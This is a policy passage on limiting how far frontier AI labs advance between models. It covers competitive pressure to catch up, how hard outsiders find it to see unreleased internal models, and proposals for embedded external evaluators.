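A developer that pauses alone may later take a larger step than it planned. Suppose two companies are level and each advances half an order of magnitude every six months. If one pauses for six months and then wants to catch up by its next release, it has to advance a full order of magnitude in one step. OpenAI presents its proposal partly as a way to stop cautious companies from falling behind, and a shared limit would also remove this reason for large steps.

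Catching up is less risky than going first, because other people have already seen what systems at that level can do. But they have observed only their own systems. A model's tendencies depend on how it was trained, so a company that catches up could still build a model with a dangerous tendency that its competitors' models don't have.

Competition also gives developers a defensible reason not to slow down. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. He believes there is little time to use the best available models to secure critical computer systems. But he adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. The need for defence is also a better argument for giving defenders early access to an existing model than for making the next one much larger.

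Shared limits on step size would work only if outsiders could see the steps, and released models are a poor guide to them. The data Kaplan published include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable released model. An inspector who looked only at releases might later record one large step where Anthropic had taken several smaller ones. That record would accurately describe what the public experienced, but it would understate how much opportunity Anthropic had to test the models in between.

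Log-perplexity is hard for outsiders to check because each company measures it on private code. Pachocki also acknowledges that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, though he thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators from several outside organisations work within the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI systems. These evaluators could at least count the internal models and compare each with the one before it.

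In its work at Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted, but it could not publish most of the evidence. That level of disclosure might be enough for step limits. The public doesn't need to know how a company improved its model to know that the improvement was larger than the company had promised, as long as the evaluators are free to say so before the next training run begins.
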